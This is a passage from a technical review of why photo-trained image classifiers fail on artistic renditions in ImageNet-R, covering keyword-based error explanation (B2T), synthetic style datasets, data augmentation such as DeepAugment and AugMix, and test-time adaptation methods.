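This may be why the ten keywords leave out so many kinds of rendition. ImageNet-R's file names include labels for sculpture, toy, embroidery, origami and graffiti, but none of these words is on the list. Most of the list is drawing words, and line drawings could make up a large part of the set, since many came from ImageNet-Sketch. YAKE also ranks phrases higher when they recur in the captions, so a rare style may never reach the scoring step. ClipCap could remove other styles by describing a plush tiger as just a tiger. The absence of "origami" is therefore no evidence that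 ResNet-50 classifies origami well.

Running B2T on the renditions alone would remove part of the problem, because the score would then compare renditions the network got right with those it got wrong, and a word such as "art" would have no built-in advantage. Common styles would still have more influence than rare ones, so a list sorted by accuracy, with the number of images beside each keyword, would better show which styles are hardest.

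### Score and accuracy

In the ImageNet-R table, keywords' scores are only weakly related to their accuracy. Kim, Mo and colleagues write that keywords with high scores tend to have low accuracy, and treat this as confirmation that the score works. But the correlation between the two, calculated from the table's ten rows of rounded accuracies, is about −0.14, where −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a perfect straight line as the score rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. "Tattoo" has the lowest accuracy but only the fifth-highest score. "Hand drawn illustration" has the highest score and "digital art" the lowest, yet the accuracy for "digital art" is less than 4 points higher.

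Ten keywords are too few to show whether there is a relationship. If they were a random sample, a correlation of −0.14 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The keywords also overlap, and they all come from the top of the list, so words with scores near or below zero are missing. Including those words might reveal a clearer relationship.

The 2024 paper reports a correlation of −0.95 for the waterbird class of the Waterbirds dataset, not for ImageNet-R. Most waterbirds in that dataset appear against water, and the classifier tends to go wrong when the background is land, so "forest" and "woods" have high scores. The researchers know each picture's background, so they can check whether the keywords are correct, which is harder to do for a mixture of renditions.

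The −0.95 is also based on a different measure of accuracy, derived from AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of another. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The accuracies in the keyword tables are the share of right answers among images with the keyword in their captions.

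The correlation between score and accuracy seems to depend heavily on how accuracy is measured. With the accuracies from the paper's own waterbird table, it is about −0.06 instead of −0.95, so the mismatch on ImageNet-R is not peculiar to art. A keyword's score and its caption-based accuracy can differ because they are based on different sets of images, as in the example with the lighthouse drawing. A strong correlation with one measure of accuracy therefore does not imply a strong correlation with the other.

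B2T has better support as a way of finding keywords. In tests on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, CLIP used B2T's keywords to pick out the groups that the classifiers had trouble with, and was more accurate than Domino or Failure Direction. For a blond-hair classifier that often failed on men, the top keyword was "man".

In *Revisiting B2T*, El Kayouhi, Asma and colleagues (2025) repeated the original research using both the public code and their own. They confirmed that B2T can extract such keywords from captions, that it can determine whether a word represents a bias, and that it does better than the other methods. They only partly confirmed that adding the keywords to CLIP's text prompts improves its accuracy. They rejected the claim that B2T can find wrong labels in a dataset, because it failed to find relevant ones. B2T is therefore unlikely to help much in finding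 the few hundred wrong labels that ImageNet-R probably contains.

### Keywords for other models

If two models make different kinds of mistakes, their keywords should differ. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's keywords included "work out" and "supermarket", which suggest crowded or complicated scenes. A vision transformer classified such pictures correctly, and it was not misled by the cat next to the toilet tissue.

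For ImageNet-R, *Bias-to-Text* compares two vision transformers of the same size (ViT-B), one trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and the other part of CLIP. CLIP classified 74.4% of the mixture correctly, and the photo-trained network 52.8%. At least some of that advantage must come from the renditions. Even if CLIP had classified every photograph correctly, it would need 48.8% accuracy on the renditions to reach 74.4% overall, well above the 29% calculated for the ResNet-50.

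CLIP's highest-scoring keyword is "dog", at 0.64, followed by "art" at 0.55. "Drawing", "tattoo" and "step by step" appear on both models' lists:

| Keyword | Photo-trained: score | Photo-trained: accuracy | CLIP: score | CLIP: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawing | 1.61 | about 30% | 0.45 | about 70% |
| tattoo | 1.27 | about 10% | 0.48 | about 60% |
| step by step | 0.53 | about 30% | 0.36 | about 80% |

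The accuracies are more informative than the scores in this comparison. If both models classified the same sample, each keyword picks out the same images for both, and CLIP classified far more of them correctly. Its accuracy on tattoos is still below its overall accuracy. "Step by step" has a positive score even though CLIP was more accurate on those images than on the mixture as a whole, so this is another case where the score and the accuracy conflict.

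"Dog" names an object, not a style. It may score high because CLIP had to use short text descriptions to tell ImageNet's many dog breeds apart. Many of CLIP's remaining mistakes may be photographs of dogs that it labeled with the wrong breed. Kim, Mo and colleagues take the lower scores for style words as a sign that CLIP is less affected by the change from photographs to art, and the accuracies support this interpretation.

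Lower scores alone would be weaker evidence, because a model can get them by doing badly on photographs. Suppose a network correctly classifies 76% of photographs and 30% of renditions. A style word whose cosine similarity is 0.04 higher for renditions than for photographs then scores about 1.8. If only the accuracy on photographs changes, falling to 50%, the score drops to about 0.8, because photographs now make up more of the mistakes and a word for art describes the mistakes less well. The gap between error rates on renditions and photographs has the same weakness.

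The photo-trained side of the comparison also has a problem, because the list for the ViT-B is identical to the one for the ResNet-50, with the same ten keywords, the same scores to two decimal places and the same overall accuracy of 52.8%. Two networks with such different designs would hardly make exactly the same errors. Most likely, the ResNet-50 results were copied into the transformer's column by mistake, or the column is mislabelled. The duplicate list remains in the 2024 version.

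If so, the comparison is between a convolutional network trained on photographs and a vision transformer trained on web images and text. Because the models differ in both design and training, the keywords cannot separate the effects of the two. The large difference in accuracy would still be real, but the researchers could not attribute it to CLIP's training alone.

The 2024 version extends the comparison to DINO and MAE, two methods that train networks on images without class labels. DINO teaches a network to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture. MAE hides most of a picture and trains the network to fill in the missing patches. The natural baseline for either would be a ViT-B, the same architecture, trained on labelled photographs. Because the comparison uses the ResNet-50 list instead, a keyword that appears for DINO or MAE but not for the baseline could reflect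 the training method, the architecture or both.

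## Does naming the style explain the error?

The keyword "sketch" describes ResNet-50's mistakes on B2T's mixture of photographs and ImageNet-R images, because it fits the misclassified pictures better than the correctly classified ones. This does not establish a prediction that the network is more likely to misclassify a sketch than another picture of the same object. It also does not establish that the style caused the mistakes, which would mean that the network would have recognised the object if the same picture had not been a sketch.

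### From description to prediction

The CLIP score supports the description of the style but no particular explanation of the error. In B2T's mixture, any word for non-photographic images tends to score well, whether the network fails because of missing fur, strange proportions or plain backgrounds.

A prediction requires a comparison of error rates. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a paper on medical images, defines an error attribute as one for which

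e(class y, with the attribute) ≫ e(class y, without it)

where e is the error rate and ≫ means "much greater than". The comparison stays within one class because some objects are harder than others. Suppose a network gets 50% of lighthouses and 10% of hyenas right in every style. If 80% of the sketches show hyenas and 80% of the paintings show lighthouses, its accuracy is 18% on sketches and 42% on paintings, although style makes no difference.

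B2T also reports an accuracy for each keyword, which is closer to a prediction but combines all the classes. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* reports that ResNet-50 was right on 16.2% of the images with "sketch" in their captions and 29.2% of those with "drawing". Its average accuracy on the renditions in this sample works out at about 29%. "Sketch" therefore seems to identify harder renditions, while "drawing" does not, despite having the second-highest CLIP score on the list.

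A comparison within ImageNet-R alone would test the prediction properly. One could compare tiger tattoos with other renditions of tigers, repeat this for every class and average the differences. This would not require a captioning program, because the file names include style labels. But even a clear result would not establish the cause. Tattoos appear on curved skin, often with an arm or a back around them, and the skin itself might cause the errors.

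Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, ran a similar check on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their method, VisDiff, captions two sets of images, asks the language model GPT-4 to suggest differences between the captions, and ranks the suggestions with CLIP. For photographs that both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 misclassified, one of the top two descriptions was "people interacting with objects". The researchers then used a separate object detector to find photographs with people. ResNet-50 classified 67.2% of these correctly, compared with 70.0% of those without people. The description did predict errors, but the difference in accuracy was only 2.8 percentage points.

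### Changing the picture

Testing whether an attribute causes errors means changing it and seeing whether the errors change. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used an image generator to make photographs of an object, captioned the ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and used the captions as prompts for new images. The network misclassified 0.48% of generated images of flies, but 4.11% when they added to the prompt that the fly was on a flower. Similar failures occurred with real pictures from Google Images. However, their prompts asked for "a realistic photograph", and they left sketches to future work.

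A generator can also change more than the prompt specifies. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier classified only 2% of the resulting images correctly. But Stable Diffusion's plates were nearly always empty, while ImageNet's usually have food on them. The researchers then trained a new "word" for the generator for each ImageNet class, using that class's training images, so that its plates looked like ImageNet's. Accuracy on these plates fell from 90% to 75% when they were in the grass, but to 6% when they were empty. Photographs of real plates confirmed that the missing food was the main problem.

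If someone mixed the first set of pictures with ordinary ImageNet plates and ran B2T, it would probably return "grass", which would describe the errors accurately but explain them poorly. "Illustration" could mislead in the same way if illustrators tend to leave out something else the network needs.

Vendrow and colleagues used their method to generate 23 kinds of change, including oil paintings, black-and-white pencil sketches and embroidery. Pencil sketches and embroidery reduced the accuracy of a range of classifiers far more than the other 21 kinds, which included oil paintings. B2T's keywords for ImageNet-R do not include embroidery, so this result is some evidence that the list misses a difficult style. However, the team used CLIP to discard generated images in which the object or style was unclear, and only 33% of the embroideries passed, so the result may not hold for embroidery in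 general.

### The same photographs as cartoons and drawings

Salvador and Oberman (2022), in *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing*, made the matched pairs that ImageNet-R lacks by converting ImageNet images in two ways. For the cartoons they used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real examples. For the coloured pencil drawings they used simple image processing instead. The table gives Salvador and Oberman's accuracies for eight ImageNet classifiers, with the loss from each conversion in percentage points:

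| Classifier | Original | Cartoon | Drawing | Loss on cartoons | Loss on drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.1% | 15.5% | 17.4 | 41.1 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 24.6 | 53.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 54.0% | 23.7% | 22.2 | 52.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 27.6% | 17.3 | 46.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 62.4% | 31.8% | 16.9 | 47.5 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.5% | 57.9% | 27.1% | 20.6 | 51.4 |
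| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 69.0% | 46.9% | 12.0 | 34.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.3% | 69.0% | 44.6% | 14.3 | 38.7 |

Each picture shows the same scene before and after conversion, so the conversion must have caused the loss of accuracy. But a new collection of images can be harder for reasons unrelated to style. *ImageNet-D* (Rusak et al., 2022) tested classifiers on six kinds of image, from "Real" to "Quickdraw". The best model's error rose from 11.6% on ImageNet to 29.2% on the "Real" images.

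The conversions still do not isolate a single cue. Turning a photograph into a pencil drawing changes its texture, colours and edges at once, so a 52-point loss fits several of the explanations for errors on art.

The synthetic styles also differ from human art. On artworks from Behance, a photo-trained classifier did worse on comics than on graphite drawings, but all eight classifiers tested on the synthetic images did much better on cartoons than on drawings. A likely reason is that the program keeps the photograph's proportions, while a cartoonist redraws the animal with a large head and a few thick lines. The two studies used different classes and classifiers, so the reversal is only suggestive.

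Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*. They trained a ResNet-18 further on the synthetic cartoons or drawings, and in most cases its accuracy on ImageNet-R fell below the original 33.1%. If the synthetic styles were close to human ones, accuracy should have risen. But further training on one narrow kind of image can also make a network worse at other kinds, which may have hidden a benefit.

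Conversion can also damage the object itself. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of images repainted by style transfer, warns that the main object can become unrecognisable even to people. The collection uses styles on which a classifier kept most of its accuracy, at least 80% on average. This makes the dataset usable, but the same filter would be wrong for finding out which styles classifiers fail on, because it removes the worst ones. A fair test would keep every converted picture whose main object people can still recognise.

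### What the captioner and CLIP can name

Kim, Mo and colleagues show that captions can fail badly on specialised images. ClipCap gave chest X-rays nonsensical captions such as "broken nose", and its captions for aerial images were correct but trivial, such as "city from the air". Kim, Mo and colleagues conclude that specialised fields need their own captioning models.

Drawings are much more common on the web than X-rays, so ClipCap should work better on ImageNet-R than on X-rays. It could still miss an unusual technique, or give several techniques the same name. A style that CLIP does not recognize could also get a low score even if the captions named it correctly.

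Kim, Mo and colleagues did compare ClipCap with four other captioning models. All five produced "man" for the blond-hair classifier on CelebA, "forest" and "bamboo" for waterbirds, and "beach" for land birds. Only ClipCap produced "rainforest". ClipCap missed "ocean" in this comparison, although "ocean" is the top keyword for land birds elsewhere in the paper, so the keywords may also vary between runs of the same model.

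CLIP and three alternative scoring models also ranked the main keywords in much the same order, but the sign of a score was less consistent. "Face" scored −0.28 with CLIP but between 0.44 and 1.46 with the others, so a score just above zero means little.

Both comparisons used only CelebA and Waterbirds, which contain photographs, so they do not show that the captioning models would agree on "tattoo" or "hand drawn illustration". The models also learned from similar web data and may miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers.

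Dunlap and colleagues tested whether VisDiff could name the styles in ImageNet-R. For each of 14 styles, they gave it 500 images in that style and 500 ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. They pooled the results with those of 23 similar tests on the images generated by Vendrow's team. On a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for a partial match, VisDiff scored 0.78 for its top description and 0.96 for the best of its top five.

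These tools can therefore name most of the styles when somebody has already sorted the images, but a classifier's errors mix many styles. VisDiff seems to tolerate some mixing. On 50 difficult pairs of image sets, swapping about 30% of the images between the two sets lowered the score for its top description from 63% to 49%.

### Other ways to put errors into words

Domino and Failure Direction, the older methods that B2T beat on Waterbirds and CelebA, also depend on CLIP. Domino uses a mixture model to divide CLIP's vectors into overlapping clusters, taking the classifier's errors into account. Failure Direction uses a support vector machine to find the flat boundary that best separates the images in a class that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. Either method could find a group of misclassified sketches without captions, but would still need CLIP to describe the group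 in words.

More recent methods give language models a larger role. *VISLIX* (2025) uses them to write free-form summaries of groups of errors, which can include details that a keyword leaves out. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose reasons for failure, then tests them statistically, so a plausible but wrong reason is less likely to be accepted. Both were designed for object detection, where a model must locate objects as well as name them. *GH-ESD* notes that the usual tests for such methods rely on artificial correlations like the one in Waterbirds.

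Even a better-written description comes from outside the classifier. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that such explanations can miss the true source of an error. For one group of women whom a CelebA model misclassified, B2T's explanation was "native" and Domino's was "man".

*CB-SLICE* instead uses a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts attributes that people have named, such as "medium size", and then predicts the class from these attributes alone. Researchers can change one attribute inside the model and see how the prediction changes. On the Waterbirds dataset, *CB-SLICE* found a group of land birds that the model mistook for waterbirds because it wrongly judged them to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so a keyword such as "ocean"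 would have only partly explained the errors.

Konforti and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, none of which involves a change from photographs to art. A version for art could show whether a network fails to detect the stripes on a drawn tiger or detects them and still gives the wrong answer. It would need a good list of attributes for each of the 200 classes, and it would explain the errors of a concept bottleneck model, not those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

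### From a keyword to a repair

A keyword can be useful without naming the cause of an error. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out that developers need to know where a model is weak so they can decide what new data to collect. If the keyword is "sketch", they can collect sketches even if they don't know why sketches are hard to classify.

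Kim, Mo and colleagues used the keywords to retrain classifiers on the data they already had. CLIP first sorted the training images into groups, for example blond men and blond women. The classifier then trained with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which reduces the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. The table gives the resulting accuracy for the worst group and for all images:

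| Training | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| DRO with B2T keywords | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| DRO with the dataset's own group labels | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

Accuracy for the worst groups rose much higher while average accuracy fell slightly, and the keywords worked as well as the dataset's own labels. These results don't prove that every keyword was meaningful, because accuracy for the worst group on CelebA was still 90.0% when the researchers added the irrelevant word "face" to "man".

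They did not report retraining for ImageNet-R, where DRO would face a difficulty because it can only give more weight to images already in the training set. CelebA includes some blond men, but ImageNet includes very few renditions. If renditions make up 1.6% of the training images, as in the sample of validation images that Mayilvahanan's team checked, there would be about 20,000, or an average of 20 per class. They are probably spread unevenly, with many in classes such as triceratops.

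Results on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, suggest that such small groups limit the gain from reweighting. Kim, Mo and colleagues made dogs indoors and cats outdoors progressively rarer. At a setting of 12%, DRO with keywords raised accuracy for the worst group from 50.0% to 74.5%. At 1%, it rose only from 37.5% to 51.6%, and in a version with ten classes from 63.2% to 65.2%. For ImageNet-R, a keyword would probably help more in choosing which pictures to add than in reweighting the few already in the training data.

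## Which changes make photo-trained classifiers better on renditions?

Several methods reduce a classifier's error on ImageNet-R without adding sketches to its training data. In the 2020 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, the best of these methods trained ResNet-50 on distorted copies of its original training photographs, which lowered its error from 63.9% to 53.2%.

### The 2020 comparison

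Hendrycks and colleagues report these error rates:

| Network and training | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 0.0 |
| + speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | +2.5 |
| + style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | +8.7 |
| + AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | +1.9 |
| + DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | +4.6 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | +11.0 |
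| + adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | no reliable estimate |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% | −2.5 |
| + self-attention (CBAM) | 7.0% | 63.2% | −2.9 |
| ResNet-152, standard | 6.8% | 58.7% | +0.8 |

The last column uses the line fitted earlier to six standard networks. Small values mean little, because those six networks lie up to 1.5 points from the line.

The larger network, ResNet-152, does better on both photographs and renditions. Larger ResNeXt networks also do better on both, with ImageNet-R error falling from 62.3% at 25 million weights to 57.5% at 88 million. These networks' gains on renditions are about what their gains on photographs would predict.

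"Self-attention" in this comparison means small modules added to a convolutional network, not the layers of a vision transformer. The modules strengthen some features and weaken others, depending on the picture. One module, CBAM, lowered the ImageNet-R error by only 0.7 points. Another, SE, made three larger networks slightly better on photographs but 0.3 to 1.6 points worse on renditions. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset also helped very little.

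Training with speckle noise helped slightly, while adversarial training made the network worse on both renditions and photographs. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by 1 + x, where x is drawn from a normal distribution. Adversarial training changes each photograph's colour values slightly, here by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, in a way that increases the loss, and trains the network on the altered picture.

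### Repainting and simple edits

Style transfer repaints the training photographs in the styles of artworks, as Geirhos and colleagues did. Every object still comes from a photograph, so strictly speaking this adds no renditions of the 200 classes, but the network learns from brushstrokes and colours taken from art. This improved its accuracy on renditions and slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

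AugMix, which uses no art, applies random chains of simple edits to a photograph, such as shifting it, reducing the number of shades (posterising) or inverting the bright areas (solarising), and blends the results with the original. It lowered error on ImageNet-R by 5.0 points, nearly as much as style transfer, but it also improved accuracy on photographs. An ordinary ResNet-101 has the same 7.1% error on photographs as ResNet-50 with AugMix, and its 60.7% error on ImageNet-R is only 1.8 points higher. Much of AugMix's benefit may therefore come from making the network better in general.

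### How DeepAugment works

DeepAugment alters photographs with a neural network that takes in a picture and produces another picture. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks. EDSR normally makes small images larger and sharper, and CAE compresses an image and reconstructs it. With their weights intact, both would return something close to the original. DeepAugment damages them on purpose:

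1. It loads the network's normal weights and applies a random selection of distortions to them, such as reversing their signs, setting some to zero or flipping the filters.
2. It passes a photograph through the damaged network and also distorts the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. For example, it may reverse the sign of a random part of them.
3. It saves the resulting picture with the original photograph's label.
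4. It moves on to the next photograph. Each time, there is a 5% chance that it reloads the normal weights and chooses new distortions, so on average about 20 photographs in a row share the same damaged weights.
5. After processing the whole training set with both networks, it trains the classifier on the originals and both distorted versions together.

Distorting a photograph of a tiger might give it strange colours and smeared stripes, but the tiger usually stays in the same place and keeps roughly the same outline. The classifier is still trained to label the image "tiger", which should make it depend less on the exact appearance of fur. The distortions were not carefully selected or tuned for art.

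In the supplement, Hendrycks and colleagues report a lower ImageNet-R error with both source networks (57.8%) than with EDSR alone (60.3%) or CAE alone (58.5%).

They also tested whether the picture-making network needs any training at all. Noise2Net, a variant of DeepAugment, uses a network with random weights. It passes each photograph through four blocks, each of which computes

output = x + ε × f(x)

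where x is the picture entering the block, f is a small random network and ε is a random number between 0.375 and 0.75 that controls the strength of the distortion. Adding x back keeps the object visible. Noise2Net chooses new weights for every batch and processes each picture in the batch differently, so it can create the distortions during training instead of saving them beforehand.

The error with Noise2Net was 57.6%, slightly lower than with the two trained networks, EDSR and CAE, and combining all three lowered it to 56.0%. Varied distortions that leave the object recognisable therefore seem to be enough to reduce the error, even without what EDSR and CAE learned about images.

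DeepAugment and AugMix seem to help in different ways. DeepAugment alone reduced the error by 6.1 percentage points and AugMix alone by 5.0, while using both reduced it by 10.7, almost the sum of the two. The combination also lowered the error of a larger network, the 88-million-weight ResNeXt-101, from 57.5% to 47.9%.

The effect on ordinary photographs varies between studies. In the 2020 experiments, DeepAugment slightly improved ResNet-50's accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set, while style transfer lowered it by 1.5 points. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports larger losses. From a baseline of 69.5%, accuracy fell by 0.2 points with AugMix, 4.4 with DeepAugment and 15.1 with style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar loss from style transfer when they trained only on repainted photographs, so the proportion of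 unaltered photographs in the training data may explain some of the difference between studies.

### The comparison with 1,000 times more data

Hendrycks and colleagues write in their abstract that their new method "outperforms models pretrained with 1000× more labeled data". This result is on ImageNet-C, the set of artificially damaged photographs, though a reader could easily take it as a result on ImageNet-R.

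The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a network's errors with AlexNet's. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. The ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images scored 51.7, while the same design trained on ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 44.5.

The order is reversed on ImageNet-R, where the augmented network has an error of 47.9% and the Instagram network 24.2%, probably because Instagram contains a lot of art. The two tests favour different methods because training on distorted photographs prepares a network well for damaged ones, but is a poorer substitute for training on drawings.

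### The dispute over synthetic augmentation

Researchers already disagreed about whether artificial changes to photographs can prepare a network for natural shifts. Taori and colleagues argued that robustness to synthetic shifts, such as added noise, often behaves differently from robustness to natural ones, such as photographs from a new source. The main exception they found was training on more data, which helped across natural shifts.

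Hendrycks and colleagues argued against a stronger version of this claim, that robustness methods "cannot help with natural distribution shifts". Their results on ImageNet-R refute it. The renditions are a natural shift because people made them for their own purposes, and artificial augmentation still reduced the error by more than 10 points. The gain is also far larger than the network's accuracy on photographs would predict, so it passes the test that Taori and colleagues proposed.

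Taori and colleagues accept that DeepAugment is effective on ImageNet-R. Their broader warning that synthetic results often fail to carry over is compatible with that, and some of the other 2020 results support it:

| Training | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Real blurry photographs (error) | ImageNet-R (error) | French storefronts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 58.7% | 63.9% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 56.9% | 62.1% | 57.4% |
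| Style transfer | 69.3 | 56.7% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 54.4% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 54.2% | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 51.7% | 53.2% | not reported |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 65.8 | 54.8% | 62.8% | not reported |

Every method in the table that helped with artificially damaged images also helped with the blurry photographs, which came from Flickr. This is good evidence that results on a synthetic test can predict results on its natural counterpart.

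By contrast, augmentation barely helped on the storefront test, in which networks learned to recognise types of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies, from street photographs taken in North America. Their error was about twice as high on photographs from France as on new North American ones. AugMix reduced the error on the French photographs by 1.3 points, while DeepAugment and style transfer increased it slightly. Distorting colours and surfaces does little to help a network recognise businesses in a country where the buildings look different.

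A good score on ImageNet-C also doesn't reliably predict a good score on ImageNet-R. AugMix and ImageNet-21K pretraining have almost the same mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, but AugMix lowered the ImageNet-R error by 5.0 points and pretraining by only 1.1. The weak result for pretraining also counts against Taori and colleagues' conclusion that more data is the method that works.

The ImageNet-R results show that synthetic augmentation can help with a natural shift, but the storefront results are evidence that it doesn't help with natural shifts in general. The augmentation methods seem to work best when the new images differ from the training photographs in texture and fine detail.

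### Progress since 2020

Researchers have developed many more augmentations since then. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of how training affects a network's ability to detect unfamiliar images, includes PixMix, PRIME and NoisyMix alongside DeepAugment and AugMix. PixMix mixes photographs with fractals and other abstract patterns. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, it lowered accuracy on photographs by 2.6 points. The same paper found only a weak relationship between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness, so the accuracy a method loses on photographs is a poor guide to how much it helps on renditions.

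Newer architectures have lowered the ImageNet-R error further. The best recent result for a network trained on ImageNet-1K alone appears to come from EVT-L, a vision transformer with built-in information about how close image patches are to one another. *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026) reports that it reaches 56.9% accuracy on ImageNet-R, an error of 43.1%.

This is 14.4 points better than the standard ResNeXt-101 from 2020, but only 4.8 points better than the same network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The comparison is rough, because the papers may score predictions differently and vision transformers usually train with a lot of augmentation too. Still, even in 2026, a network trained only on ImageNet photographs seems to misclassify more than two in five renditions.

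Some recent papers give higher figures for an older vision transformer, ViT-B/16. *ZOTTA* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.5% accuracy on ImageNet-R for a ViT-B/16 it describes as trained on ImageNet-1K. Another 2026 paper gives the same figure, along with 75.5% on the new ImageNet photographs collected by Recht and colleagues, which is very high for a network of this age and size. Both papers probably used the most common copy of ViT-B/16, which was trained on ImageNet-21K before its final training on ImageNet-1K. If so, these scores do not show what ImageNet-1K can achieve alone, and they suggest that the benefit of ImageNet-21K, which was small for ResNet-50, may not be small for every architecture and training recipe.

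Zhang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network differently from the standard version. It classified 40.2% of the renditions correctly, compared with about 36% for the standard version. The training recipe may also differ, so group normalisation may not explain all of the four-point improvement.

### Test-time adaptation

All the methods so far finish changing the network before it classifies any renditions. Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the network as it classifies the test images, which lets it learn from renditions without using their labels.

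The earliest approach, as Li and Shelhamer describe it, changes only the batch normalisation layers, which occur throughout a standard ResNet-50. These layers rescale each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, both computed from the training photographs. Features have different averages in drawings, so they come out badly scaled. The approach recomputes both values from the current batch of test images.

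Tent, a later method, also changes a few of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty with the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a network gives a drawing a probability of 0.5 for tiger, 0.3 for leopard and 0.2 for zebra. The entropy is 1.03. If an update changes these probabilities to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.61. Tent makes a small update of this kind after each batch, adjusting only the scale and shift of the normalisation layers.

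The update helps if the drawing does show a tiger, but reinforces the mistake if it shows a leopard. The method therefore depends on the network being right often enough at the start, and many later versions try to leave out images on which its predictions look unreliable.

*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested such adaptation methods on a standard ResNet-50. Recomputing the normalisation values raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.2% to 39.6%, and Tent raised it to 42.1%. The best method, CMF, reached 46.0%, close to the 46.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues got from DeepAugment and AugMix without adaptation.

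The table shows the best result for each of four networks. The figures for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 come from *Tempora*, those for the ResNet-50 with group normalisation from *ZOTTA*, and those for CLIP from a comparison described below.

| Network | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 46.0% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 40.2% | 51.4% | 19% |
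| ViT-B/16 | 59.5% | 66.2% | 17% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 20% |

The stronger networks gain fewer points, but they also have fewer errors left to correct. In each case, the best method removes between 15% and 20% of the errors. That method was picked from several after the results were known, so someone choosing a method in advance should expect a smaller improvement.

The choice also depends on the network. The 51.4% comes from SAR, a method that skips uncertain images and those likely to cause unstable updates. On the standard ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, SAR reached only 42.9%. Li and Shelhamer note that SAR's designers intended it for other types of normalisation and discouraged using it with batch normalisation.

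### When adaptation goes wrong

Adaptation can make a network worse. SHOT-IM, which trains a network to make confident predictions for each image and varied predictions across images, reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 59.5% to 52.7%. The network seems to have adapted too much. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed only 2.5 seconds of adaptation in total and then froze the network, its accuracy rose to 64.9%. With 20 seconds, it was 58.7%, slightly lower than without adaptation.

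Stopping adaptation early can also fail. With a one-second limit, Tent and several similar methods left the standard ResNet-50 about 0.5% accurate once adaptation stopped, no better than guessing among 200 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute such collapses to how the updates interact with the stored batch normalisation values.

The extra computation also takes time. In one simulation, images arrived as fast as the unadapted ResNet-50 could process them, and any that arrived while the network was busy were lost. CMF kept up with only a quarter of the batches and classified 11.4% of all the images correctly, compared with 36.1% for the unadapted network. NEO, which changes no weights and needs much less computation, classified 38.8% correctly. CMF reached its full accuracy of 46.0% only when the images arrived a quarter as fast.

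Memory can be a limit too. Most methods use backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affects the loss and has to store many intermediate values. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by nudging the weights in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the losses:

estimated gradient = [L(θ + cu) − L(θ − cu)] / 2c × u

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss and c is the size of the nudge. The method averages the result over five random directions. For ViT-B/16, it needed about 825 megabytes of memory, compared with 5,165 for Tent, but it was less accurate on ImageNet-R, at 61.5% compared with 63.9%. Unlike Tent, it also needs a small sample of the original training photographs.

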